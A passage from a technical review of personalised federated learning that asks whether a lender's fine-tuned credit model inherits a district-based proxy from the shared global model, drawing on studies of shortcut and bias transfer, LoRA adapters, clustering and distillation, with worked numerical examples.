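Differences between lenders can help the shared body keep features separate. Collins and colleagues show that, in a linear model, the body can recover all the underlying features if the clients' ideal heads differ enough. Lenders A, B and C would weight the district default rate differently relative to missed payments, so training should favour representing the two separately in a body with room for both. A single global model learns only the average combination. *FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (2022) argues that ordinary federated averaging, without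 the split, can also learn good shared features because clients take several local steps between averages.

In FedBABU, the body learns to make good predictions through a random head that no lender's data have influenced. The body and head therefore form a global model before C fine-tunes anything, and this model can use the proxy as any other global model can. If C's loans contain little information about districts, fine-tuning the head may leave that use largely in place.

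There is still some reason to avoid sharing a trained head. *FedBABU* (Oh, Kim and Yun, 2021) tested the effect of having the server train a global image model further on 10 per cent of the clients' data. Among clients with few image classes each, accuracy before fine-tuning rose from 14 to 19 per cent, but accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 63 to 50 per cent. When the server updated only the body, accuracy after fine-tuning was 61 per cent. The paper suggests that the shared head may pick up information about classes a client doesn't have, which then hinders fine-tuning. A shared head might also pick up a proxy that matters only to other lenders, with the same effect.

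LG-FedAvg instead keeps the body private and shares the head, so C's body could stop using the district default rate. But the method starts from a network that the federation trained in the ordinary way, so C's body begins with the shared features and keeps them unless local training removes them.

#### Where to divide the network

The methods above fix in advance which layers to share. Elhussein and Gürsoy (2025), in *PLayer-FL*, choose the dividing line by measurement. They gave several clients the same initial network, trained each copy on different data and compared the internal features. The early layers stayed similar and the later ones diverged, and this was already visible after one pass through the data. Their measure of whether to share layer $l$ adds up, over that layer and all earlier ones, how sensitive the error is to the weights:

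$$\mathcal{F}_l = \sum_{j=1}^{l} \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j}\left(\theta_i \nabla\theta_i\right)^2$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of weights in layer $j$, $\theta_i$ is a weight in that layer, and $\nabla\theta_i$ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The measure rises sharply at some point in the network, and clients share only the layers before that point.

Sharing the early layers of a credit model can pass the proxy to C, as with EquiFL, because the first layer contains the weights applied directly to the district default rate. Sharing early layers seems harmless in an image network, where they detect edges and textures.

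Sharing less of the network seems to help against some unwanted patterns. In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), methods that shared only part of the network largely removed a shortcut that an attacker had planted, while most methods that shared all of it did not.

### Private adapters on a shared foundation model

For large models, personalisation has moved towards small add-ons. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) describes an increasing focus on methods that adapt foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses, by training only a few extra weights. The most common add-on is a LoRA adapter. It leaves a large table of weights, $W_0$, as it is and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

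$$W_k = W_0 + B_k A_k$$

Qiao, Le and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Foundation Models for Personalized Federated Intelligence* that the shared model can be an existing one or one that organisations train together. They list credit risk assessment among the established uses of federated learning, citing a system from the Chinese bank WeBank.

What counts as inheritance depends on where the shared model comes from. An existing foundation model may have learned to associate certain places with poverty or crime from its training text, without any contribution from the lenders. If C's stand-alone model used the same foundation model, it would contain the same association, so comparing it with the personalised model would not show where the association came from. C would also need a comparison model that doesn't use the foundation model.

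*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives a typical procedure, for language models that learn from people's preferences between answers. In each round:

1. The server sends the shared base to the selected clients.
2. Each client adds its own saved adapter and trains the base and adapter together.
3. The client sends back the changes to the base and keeps the adapter private.

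This may keep part of a proxy out of the shared model, because the adapters absorb some of the differences between clients. In a one-weight version of the lending example, suppose each lender's weight is the sum of a shared part and a private part, which both start at zero and learn at the same speed. The shared part settles at 0.4 instead of 0.8. The private parts settle at 1.0 for A, −0.1 for B and −0.3 for C, so each lender ends up with the weight that best fits its own loans. This requires all three lenders to have informative data. A lender whose borrowers all lived in one district would learn almost no private part, so its weight would be close to the shared part.

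Even the smallest LoRA adapter can cancel a single input's effect on a layer. If the input varies along the unit vector $u$, the adapter only has to represent the change $-W_0 u u^\top$. Removing a proxy spread over many directions, such as one that combines a postcode, a branch and the wording of an application, would need a larger adapter.

*FedLAFP* (2026) tested the effect of this limit on an artificial linear problem where the researchers knew which changes were common to all clients and which were specific to one. An adapter without LoRA's restriction captured the client-specific changes better, while LoRA better preserved the common ones through averaging. The researchers therefore recommend LoRA for the shared part and the less restricted adapter for the private part. These results suggest that this arrangement would also give C more capacity to undo a complicated proxy.

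*HiLoRA* (2026) adds three adapters to the same model: one for all clients, one for a group of similar clients and one for the individual client. It trains them to be orthogonal, meaning they work along different directions, to keep shared and personal knowledge separate. If the shared adapter uses the direction that carries a proxy feature, strict orthogonality could stop the client's own adapter from cancelling that proxy.

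*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to generate each client's adapter. Because the hypernetwork learns from many lenders, it can transfer their patterns to C's adapter, so the adapter may carry a proxy too, even though it looks private. C would have to run the swap test on the complete model to find out, because testing the base alone would miss the adapter's contribution.

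### Clustered federated learning

In the version of clustering from Mansour and colleagues, HypCluster, the federation looks for $q$ models, one for each group of similar clients, that together minimise

$$\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\ \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,q\}} L_k(h_i)$$

where $L_k(h_i)$ is the error of model $h_i$ on client *k*'s data. The server starts with $q$ models. In each round it picks some clients, assigns each one to the model with the lowest error on its data, and trains each model for a few steps on the data of the clients assigned to it. These two steps repeat until training ends, and each client then takes the model that suits it best.

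Giving groups of clients separate models can remove most of a proxy before any local adaptation. If A has its own model and B and C share another, the shared model's weight on the district default rate is the average of 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.2. Even if C's borrowers are concentrated in one district, C's weight after 20 steps of fine-tuning would be 0.19, compared with 0.73 if C started from the single global model.

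However, C has to end up in the right group. If C had borrowers in many districts, A's model, with its weight of 1.4, would add 3.38 to C's error, so C would clearly reject it. If nearly all of C's borrowers were in one district, A's model would add only 0.04. C would then join A if A's model handled missed payments slightly better, and would take on an even heavier proxy than the global model's. C chooses a group only by how low the error is on its own data, which doesn't test the model in districts where C has no borrowers.

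Accuracy may not help C choose between clustering and a single model either. On handwritten characters from 2,500 people, Mansour and colleagues found that two clusters raised average accuracy from 84.3 to 89.1 per cent. After fine-tuning, the single model reached 90.0 per cent and the clusters 90.2 per cent. Models with nearly equal accuracy could still have inherited quite different weights, as happens for C.

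A client in a small cluster also loses some of the benefit of a large sample. Clustering gives stand-alone models if each client has its own cluster, and the global model if all clients share one. *HiLoRA* is designed to avoid this choice by combining an adapter shared by all clients with adapters for each cluster, so a proxy can again reach C from outside its cluster.

### Different architectures linked by distillation

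Clients can also learn from one another without sharing weights, through distillation, in which one model is trained to match another's outputs. *Survey of Personalization Techniques for Federated Learning* (2020) describes FedMD, which lets clients design their own networks and links them through a public dataset. Each client scores the public records, the server averages the scores, and the clients train their models to match the average and to fit their own data.

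A proxy can pass through the scores. If the average score is higher for people in high-default districts, C's model will learn to score them higher too. For a single weight, with $p$ as the importance of matching the average and $h_{\text{pub}}$ as the variance of the district default rate in the public records, the result is

$$w = \frac{hv + p\,h_{\text{pub}}\,g}{h + p\,h_{\text{pub}}}$$

This is the earlier penalty formula with $p$ multiplied by $h_{\text{pub}}$. When nearly all of C's borrowers are in one district, $p = 1$ and the public records come from many districts ($h_{\text{pub}} = 4$), C's weight is 0.79, higher than under the ordinary penalty. If the public records all came from one district, the lenders would share no information about districts and C's weight would be 0.1. The choice of public dataset therefore matters as much as the choice of method.

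Since C designs its own network, it can also leave out the district default rate, which a single client can't do under any method that averages a complete set of weights. Its model could still reproduce the proxy's effect through a correlated input. Suppose that in the public records each extra missed payment goes with a district default rate half a unit higher. Matching the average scores would then add 0.4 (half of 0.8) to the weight on missed payments. Training on C's own loans would pull that weight back down, but any excess that remained would make the model penalise missed payments too heavily, and a swap test on districts would not detect it.

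## When local training removes an inherited proxy and when it does not

Most of the evidence on whether models keep inherited shortcuts comes from transfer learning, in which researchers train a model on one large dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller one. This resembles personalisation, where the global model is the starting model and lender C's loans are the smaller dataset. *FedDiverse* (2025) points out that researchers have rarely studied such shortcuts in federated learning. Nearly all the transfer experiments use images.

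Much of the disagreement between their results comes from what the fine-tuning data contain. C's loans might all come from one district, in which case they can't show whether the district default rate predicts default. They might come from many districts and show that the rate doesn't help predict default. Or the rate might predict default locally too, as it does at lender A.

### Local data in which the proxy never varies

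Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, planted a shortcut and looked for it after fine-tuning. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained a network on the result. They then fine-tuned the network on other collections that contained no yellow squares. To test whether the shortcut had survived, they added the square to images that the fine-tuned model $f$ classified correctly, and measured how often the answer became wrong:

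$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) \neq y \mid f(x) = y\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $T(x)$ is the same image with the square added, and $y$ is the correct answer. This is a swap test for the square. Since a square might cause errors in any model by covering part of the image, they ran the same test on networks that had started from unaltered images.

Retraining only the last layer left the shortcut in place on every dataset. Training all the layers weakened it but did not remove it, and most of the other network designs tested were more resistant to it in that case. Putting the square on more of the original images made the starting model more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned model.

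Shortcuts that nobody planted can survive too. ImageNet models associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes that don't include tennis balls. When they added a yellow circle to the test pictures, the fine-tuned model's predictions shifted heavily towards certain classes. The circle barely changed the predictions of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. This comparison is equivalent to C's stand-alone comparison, and it suggests that the fine-tuned model probably inherited the shortcut.

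In a linear model, fine-tuning can't change the response to a feature that never varies in the new data. These experiments suggest that deep networks often behave similarly.

#### Shared mechanisms and linear connectivity

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, reached a similar result and also gave a formal definition of what it means for two models to work in the same way. They consider changes to one attribute of the input at a time, such as the background of a photograph. A model is invariant to an attribute if setting it to other values doesn't increase the model's average error $L$ on a dataset $D$:

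$$L(f, D) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[L(f, D_{a})\right]$$

where $D_a$ is the same dataset with the attribute set to the value $a$. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes.

Applying this definition amounts to running a swap test on every attribute and recording only a yes or a no. It is therefore coarser than comparing decision logic, which also covers direction and strength. If C cut the weight on the district default rate from 0.8 to 0.1, and the rate still helped each model a little, the two models would count as mechanistically similar even though they decided many cases differently.

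The team also looked for a sign of dissimilarity in the weights themselves. Suppose two trained models have weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and someone blends them in gradually changing proportions. The models are linearly connected if the error of the blend never rises above a straight line between the errors at the two ends:

$$L\big((1-t)\theta_1 + t\theta_2\big) \le (1-t)\,L(\theta_1) + t\,L(\theta_2), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

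Federated averaging relies on something like this, because the average of two clients' models is one of these blends.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models with no such connection, even after reordering their neurons, must be mechanistically dissimilar. They proved this for a small network on simplified data and found supporting evidence in larger ones. The reverse doesn't follow, since connected models can still rely on different inputs. The test is useless for logistic regression because the error is a convex function of the weights, so any two models are connected, even two as different as M and D.

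Fine-tuned networks often remain connected to their starting points, which led the team to suspect that they keep the same shortcuts. They tested this by adding a small box to 60 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, with the position of the box giving away the class. After training a network on these pictures, they fine-tuned it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. The figures are percentages of test pictures:

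| Fine-tuning method | Correct, no box | Correct, box in a random position | Follows the box when the picture shows something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| All layers, small learning rate | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 70.6 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

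After ordinary fine-tuning, the model classified pictures without boxes well, so a client testing on similar data would see nothing wrong. But when a picture contained a box, the model usually predicted the class associated with the box, even when the rest of the picture showed a different class. With ten classes, a model that ignored the box would predict the box's class about 10 per cent of the time.

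The method in the last row, which is the team's own, pushes the weights away from any linear connection with the starting model and makes the internal features of pictures with and without boxes more alike. It needs both kinds of picture, so C would need loan records from other lenders' districts, which the federation exists to avoid sharing. The method was also less effective on a harder collection of 100 classes, where the final model still followed the box 46 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of the original pictures had boxes.

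Longer training, in separate runs of 100 passes over box-free data, generally left the shortcut in place at small and medium learning rates. A large learning rate removed it, but the team warns that this is likely to damage useful features too, leaving little benefit from the shared model. Fine-tuning also changed the model's logic when every original picture had a box, because that network had learned only the box and needed new features to classify the new pictures.

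### Local data that show the proxy doesn't help

Local training is more likely to remove an inherited proxy if the proxy varies in the local data. When Salman and colleagues put yellow squares on randomly chosen fine-tuning images, training all the layers removed the model's inherited reliance on the squares, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic about fine-tuning in general. They trained one network to classify photographs of celebrities by gender, and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes and chubbiness. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 photographs to detect one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often the model reports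 an attribute in people who don't have it.

For seven of the 11 attributes, the network trained on gender ended up no more biased than the most biased control. Bias carried over for the other four attributes, which were earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Carry-over was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, or was harder to recognise than gender. The choice of starting network mattered less with more photographs, and stopped mattering at about 512 for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

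Changing the mix of photographs also reduced bias. In one test, women made up 20 per cent of the people with eyebags, and the model's false positive rate was 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. Raising women's share to 30 per cent in the fine-tuning data, but not in the test data, cut the difference to 27 points, and raising it to 40 per cent cut it to 5. The AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), stayed at 0.88 with the 30 per cent share and fell slightly, to 0.85, with the 40 per cent share. Giving existing photographs different weights, without collecting new ones, also reduced bias, but by less.

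This is good evidence that local data can override a bias, but it doesn't show how much of the bias was inherited, because part of the 46-point difference probably came from the fine-tuning photographs. The remedy also requires varied data. If C lends in many districts, its loans already show that the district default rate adds nothing, but with borrowers in only one district, it has no other loans to give more weight to.

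#### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that their results differ from those of Salman and colleagues because the earlier team froze most of the network. That can't be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also found an inherited reliance on gender when they trained every layer. Their network first learned to tell old faces from young ones using photographs in which 80 per cent of the old people were men and 80 per cent of the young people were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 new photographs, with equal numbers of old men, old women, young men and young women. The final model still relied on gender more than a model whose starting dataset was balanced. A shortage of photographs can't easily explain this either, since 10,000 is well above the 4,096 that were enough for eyebags.

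The tasks may matter more. Wang and Russakovsky's network had learned to recognise gender and then had to learn a new task. The other network had already learned to use gender as a clue to age, and fine-tuning continued the same task. Personalisation is more like the second case, because the global and personalised models both predict default. But neither team varied the task on its own, so this explanation is only a guess.

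Fine-tuning can also target a bias directly. In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned medical image models biased by gender, skin tone or age. They estimated how much each weight contributed to bias and to accuracy, and made the largest changes to weights that mainly contributed to bias. They also reset part of the last layer. A few passes over a small dataset consistently reduced bias with little loss of accuracy. However, the dataset had to include examples with and without the biased feature, and a label for each person's group. C could use the district in place of a group label, but only if it had loans from more than one district.

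### Local data that support the proxy

If the proxy predicts the outcome locally, ordinary training will tend to keep it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) report an extreme case in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one component of an image network attended mainly to the corner where hospitals stamp text. After they fine-tuned all the layers, the component still did so in 121 of the 123. They explain that the text was associated with disease in the training data, so training never penalised attention to it.

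The result is weaker evidence about the model's decisions than it looks from the numbers. Disabling the component in a chest X-ray classifier changed 5 per cent of its predictions, and predictions for the affected images changed no more often than the rest. The starting network had also learned from everyday pictures, so the component may simply detect sharp contrast, and it was not an inherited rule for diagnosing disease.

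*Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) provides better evidence that fine-tuning can strengthen a shortcut. It studies screening for eye disease, where a model may partly be judging the patient's age. On a small dataset in which age and disease were closely linked, partial fine-tuning left the AUC at about 0.83 but more than doubled the drop in performance among people of matched age. On a larger dataset, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.91 and the drop stayed at about 0.01. The datasets differed in both size and the strength of the link between age and disease, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

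### How much of the model changes

Adaptation has the least scope to remove a bias when it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) examined language models adapted only through written instructions and found that biases before and after adaptation were closely correlated. The correlations were at least 0.94 for gender in a task about what pronouns refer to, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in question answering.

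By contrast, *From Global to Local* (2025) reports difficulty finding strong correlations between the original bias of a CLIP version and the bias of a new model built on it. The study compared models built on different versions of CLIP with identical training data and settings, across 28 combinations of bias measures and protected attributes. This is evidence against a simple rule that more initial bias leads to more final bias, but it doesn't show that the individual models lost their biases. The yellow squares survived fine-tuning even though their frequency in the original images made no clear difference to how strongly they survived.

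Training more layers usually does more to reduce reliance on an inherited proxy, but not always. In the experiment with boxes, retraining only the last layer reduced reliance on the box more than training all the layers did. On the 100-class collection, reliance was similar after either approach. Wang and Russakovsky cite earlier work in which retraining the last layer was enough to overcome a shortcut, though that work used about 130,000 photographs.

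*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why that can work. It reports that small networks kept a shortcut even after learning the real pattern, but that separate groups of neurons handled each. A new last layer can then favour the neurons that handle the real pattern, though this is harder if earlier layers have already mixed the two. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier layers typically do more to encode shortcuts, while later layers contribute more to forgetting the real features. If the same holds in a credit network, freezing the early layers would protect the proxy from local training.

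How the federation sets up the global model may matter too. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows that smaller starting weights in the early layers let a network both reuse inherited features and refine them later. C would normally have no control over these starting weights.

The amount of local data also affects how far the internal features change. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, ranked how closely six networks associated men and women with various objects before and after fine-tuning, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For five of the six networks, the correlation was lower after fine-tuning on the larger of two image collections. For CLIP, it was 0.65 with the larger collection and 0.87 with the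 smaller. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of objects, and it concerns internal features, not decisions.

### Evidence from federated models

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of fine-tuning methods in a federation. In one experiment, four clients trained a model on photographs of celebrities, with different links between hair colour and gender at different clients. Each client then fine-tuned the global model for 15 passes. These are the average accuracies:

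| Fine-tuning method | Client's own data | Other clients' data |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 90.6% | 73.8% |
| All layers, with a penalty for leaving the global model | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| Selected weights only | 91.4% | 77.3% |
| Average of several fine-tuned models | 89.4% | 75.3% |
| Average of models trained to combine well | 89.2% | 77.4% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 93.2% | 83.3% |

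Unrestricted fine-tuning did worst on other clients' data, perhaps because it learned the local link between gender and hair colour. But on chest X-rays split between two clients in a similar way, all six methods scored between 76 and 78 per cent on both kinds of data. Neither test shows which models used gender, since the researchers didn't change it in the images and observe the effect.

They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the internal features. For client $c$, federated feature distortion is the average distance between the features that the global model $\theta_G$ and the client's model $\theta_c$ produce from the same records:

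$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\lVert \phi(\theta_G; x_j) - \phi(\theta_c; x_j)\right\rVert_2$$

where $\phi$ gives the internal features of record $x_j$. On photographs and drawings in several styles, fine-tuning all the layers at once caused severe distortion and a large loss of accuracy on other clients' data. Training the last layer first caused less of both.

Low distortion is desirable if the global features are useful, but removing a proxy would also count as distortion. A method that scores well could therefore be the one that best preserves C's inherited reliance on the district default rate. C would still need a swap test to check whether its model still relies on that rate.

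The team also tried small add-ons, including LoRA. On the same pictures in several styles, LoRA models reached 42 per cent accuracy on clients' own data and 26 per cent on other clients' data, against 69 and 58 per cent for training the last layer first. The paper gives the same 69 and 58 per cent elsewhere for a different type of network, so the comparison may not be like for like. The LoRA result still shows that an add-on can alter a model's behaviour considerably while leaving the shared weights unchanged.

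#### Class imbalance

In *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning*, Hou, Shang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct claim about inheritance, that fusing global and personal parameters or features passes the global model's imbalance on to the personalised models. They studied 20 clients adapting CLIP to collections in which some classes had many images and others very few. Before adaptation, CLIP correctly classified 66 per cent of the images from rare ImageNet classes in the clients' test data. With one existing method, which mixes shared and private features, the global model scored 47 per cent on a balanced test set and the personalised models scored 46 per cent on the clients' data.

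That is plausible, but the clients' own data were also imbalanced, and the main comparisons include no stand-alone models. Local training alone might have produced some of the same imbalance.

Their remedy first restricts training of the global model so that it keeps CLIP's balance. It then freezes that model, and each client trains a private part whose scores are added to the global scores. With both steps, personalised accuracy on the rare ImageNet classes returned to about 67 per cent. The researchers credit the private part with preventing inheritance, but their test of it on another dataset is ambiguous. Adding only the private part raised personalised accuracy on rare classes from 49 to 56 per cent, while the global model's accuracy also rose, from 42 to 60 per cent. The personalised models may have improved because they had a better global model to build on.

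Class imbalance concerns how often each outcome occurs in the training data, whereas a proxy is an input. A lender's model could underestimate everyone's risk because defaults are rare, without using the district. The remedy for imbalance might not work for a proxy, because freezing the global model would keep its weight of 0.8 on the district default rate, and C's private part would have to learn to cancel it.

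### How far the results apply to credit models

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, notes that most research on bias transfer has been on language models, with some on images. Credit models usually have far fewer inputs, and many are much simpler than image networks.

The findings about frozen layers and entangled features hardly apply to a logistic regression with a few inputs, but the need for varied local data still does. Given enough time and enough varied loans, fine-tuning will remove a proxy that doesn't help locally, so the model should not behave like the face model that kept using gender after training on balanced photographs.

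Loans also contain less information per record than photographs do. A photograph usually shows clearly whether someone is wearing earrings, but two borrowers with identical records may differ in whether they default. The uncertainty in a logistic regression weight, if the input is independent of the others, is roughly

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,q(1-q)\,V}}$$

where $n$ is the number of loans, $q$ is the share that default and $V$ is the variance of the input. Suppose 10 per cent of C's borrowers default:

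| C's loans | Variance of the district default rate | Standard error of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 500, in many districts | 4 | 0.07 |
| 500, with 19 in 20 in one district | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 10,000, with 19 in 20 in one district | 0.05 | 0.15 |

C must distinguish a weight of 0.8 from one of 0.1, which would be easy with 500 loans from many districts. If the 500 loans come mostly from one district, the standard error is almost as large as the difference, so even a fully trained stand-alone model might get the weight badly wrong. With 10,000 such loans C could probably distinguish the two, though fine-tuning would still move the weight slowly. A lender therefore can't infer how many loans it needs from the 512 and 4,096 photographs that were enough in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments.

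Some lenders use hundreds of inputs, which makes a different theoretical result relevant. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies models that are linear in their inputs but build each weight by multiplying trained numbers together. Fine-tuning such a model favours inputs that the starting model already used, provided their weights keep the same sign, but it doesn't similarly favour keeping the weights the same size. With suitable early stopping, the final model uses every relevant input, and any irrelevant inputs it uses are inherited from the starting model. This is close to C's problem, but the result doesn't apply directly to ordinary logistic regression, which doesn't build its weights this way.

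Decision trees, which are also common in credit scoring, need separate tests. One way to adapt a set of trees is to add new ones trained on local loans. The old trees keep their rules about districts, so the new ones have to offset them. The fairness review cites work in which partial knowledge of the target population improved decision trees and reduced the risk of unfair classifications, but that result does not show whether an inherited rule survives.

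An inherited proxy is easier to find in credit data than in images because the district default rate is a named column. In a logistic regression, C can find that column's weight and set it to zero before fine-tuning. If all of C's borrowers live in one district, fine-tuning will then leave the weight at zero, for the same reason it would otherwise have left it at 0.8. C would also need to zero the weights of inputs that carry the same information, such as the default rate around the nearest branch.

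## How local training can add a client's own proxies

Local training can also increase a model's reliance on a proxy. Averaging reduced lender A's weight on the district default rate from 1.4 to 0.8. If A then fine-tunes the global model on its own loans, the weight rises back towards 1.4. This may not harm A, since the rate predicts default among its borrowers. The risk is greater when a local pattern won't last. Suppose C's records come from a year when a factory closed in a high-default district and many residents fell behind on their loans. Local training would give weight to the district because it predicts default in those records, even though it may no longer do so a few years later.

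### Digits whose colours conflict between clients

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Spurious Features*, tested this with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. They created two environments in which the same colour went with different digits. Red, for example, might go with 0 in one and 1 in the other. They randomly assigned each of 50 clients to one environment, and each client trained only on pictures coloured that way. After 500 rounds of federated averaging, each client fine-tuned the global model for five passes over its own pictures.

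The researchers measured each model's accuracy in the client's own environment and in the unfamiliar one, then subtracted the second from the first. Digit shapes are equally informative in both environments, so a model that ignored colour would have a gap near zero. The global model's gap was 0.5 percentage points. Fine-tuning widened the gap within a few batches, and it reached 28.5 points by the end.

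The reported figures imply that fine-tuning raised accuracy in the client's own environment from about 85 to 99 per cent and lowered it in the other from about 85 to 70 per cent. Stopping early would have limited the loss, but a client with data from only one environment would have seen the gain but not the loss, so it couldn't have told when to stop. Chen and colleagues tried lower learning rates, changing fewer weights and stronger penalties for moving away from the global model, but accuracy on other clients' data still fell as local training continued.

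The loss also occurs without shortcuts. In *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026), two existing methods raised accuracy on clients' own mix of image classes by 7 to 13 points but lowered accuracy across all classes by about as much. This happened even though local training changed only the classifier.

Wang and colleagues repeated their test on photographs of objects with added colours, on faces where hair colour went with gender, and on pictures of actions where the background gave a clue, such as a cliff for climbing. These are the accuracy gaps in percentage points:

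| Method | Digits | Objects | Faces | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global model, unchanged | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.5 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 18.0 |
| Ditto | 25.8 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 15.1 |
| FedPAC | 23.6 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 8.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 3.1 |

Ditto's penalty for moving away from the global model helped a lot with the objects but little with the digits. Wang and colleagues explain that clients choose the penalty's strength by accuracy on their own data, which favours a weak penalty. In FedPAC, similar clients learn more from one another. They warn that this can reinforce a shortcut, because the similar clients may be those whose data has the same colouring. FedPAC's gaps were still smaller than those of plain fine-tuning.

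#### The weight on the spurious feature

For logistic regression, Wang and colleagues measure reliance by the size of the weight on the spurious feature, $|w_s|$. In the lending example this is the weight on the district default rate. They prove that it limits how much a model's average error $L$ can change between the client's own environment $D$ and another, $D'$:

$$|L_{D'} - L_D| \le \rho\,|w_s|\,W$$

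Here $W$ measures how much the feature's relation to the outcome differs between the environments, and $\rho$ is the maximum rate at which the error can change with the score. A small weight guarantees a small difference, but the difference can also be small when the weight is large. Neural networks have no single weight for colour, so the experiments use the accuracy gap instead.

### Adversarial transferability

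A client can't measure the gap without data from the other environment. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a sign that needs only the two models and the client's own records. They used adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. The client starts with a record $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and repeatedly moves it in the direction that increases the global model's error:

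$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_g(x_t), y))\big)$$

where $f_g$ is the global model, $\ell$ its error on the record, $\alpha$ the step size, and Proj keeps the altered record close to the original. The client collects the altered records that fool the global model. Adversarial transferability is the share of them that also fool the personalised model.

Two models that rely on the same features should be vulnerable to the same changes. The global digit model relied mostly on shape, so the changes mostly disturbed shape, and a personalised model that had learned the colours could still answer correctly. On the digits, objects and faces, the changes transferred less well as the accuracy gap widened.

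In a logistic regression, the error rises fastest in the direction of the weights, so transferability depends on the angle between the two models' weights:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_g \cdot w_l}{\lVert w_g\rVert\,\lVert w_l\rVert}$$

Suppose the global model and C's personalised model both give missed payments a weight of 1. If local training lowers the weight on the district default rate from 0.8 to 0.1, the weight vector rotates by about 33 degrees. Raising that weight from 0.8 to 3.0 would also rotate it by about 33 degrees. A fall in transferability therefore indicates that the models differ, but not whether C's model has gained or lost a proxy.

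#### A penalty that keeps the global model's logic

The remedy adds two penalties to fine-tuning. One makes the personalised model's predictions on the adversarial examples match the global model's, and the other keeps the two sets of weights close. Neither penalty was enough alone, and matching predictions on unaltered pictures didn't stop the gap from growing. The researchers suspect that a model can reach the same predictions on ordinary pictures using a mixture of shape and colour, which comparing decisions alone would not detect.

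With both penalties, the gap averaged 3.42 points over the four datasets, compared with 18.38 for plain fine-tuning. Average accuracy across the environments was 4.48 points higher than the global model's. Some of the advantage over rivals such as Ditto may come from how the researchers chose among trained models, because they considered transferability for their own method but only accuracy on the client's data for the others.

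The remedy assumes that the global model is a good example to follow. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues started from two global digit models with gaps of 0.5 and 2.1 points:

| | Global gap 0.5 | Global gap 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Their method | 8.1 | 12.4 |

Under the remedy, the model that started with the larger gap also finished with the larger gap. Plain fine-tuning gave the same result from both starting points, so training on the clients' own pictures outweighed the initial difference, which was small. If C applied the remedy to a global model with a weight of 0.8 on the district default rate, it would preserve the inherited proxy.

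### Why useful local features and shortcuts arrive together

C might hope to keep the local patterns that are useful and leave out the shortcuts. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Personalized Causally Invariant Representations for Heterogeneous Federated Clients*, use a causal graph to explain why this is hard. The graph divides features by what affects their relation to the outcome:

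- **Shared features** have a stable relation to the outcome at every client. Missed payments might be one.
- **Personal features** have a stable relation to the outcome that is specific to a client. Job tenure might predict default only among C's borrowers.
- **Shortcuts** have a relation to the outcome that changes with the environment, as the district's does when a factory closes.

Job tenure and the district look the same in C's records because both predict default, though neither predicts it in the same way at other lenders. Fine-tuning picks up both because both reduce the error on C's loans. Training that keeps only features with the same relation to default at every lender excludes both.

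The graph also suggests how to separate them. Among people with the same outcome and in the same environment, a shortcut doesn't depend on which client they belong to. Another lender affected by the same factory closure would see the same pattern by district, but not C's pattern for job tenure. The team's method, FedSDR, uses this in two stages. First, the clients together train a feature extractor $\Psi$ to find shortcuts, by minimising

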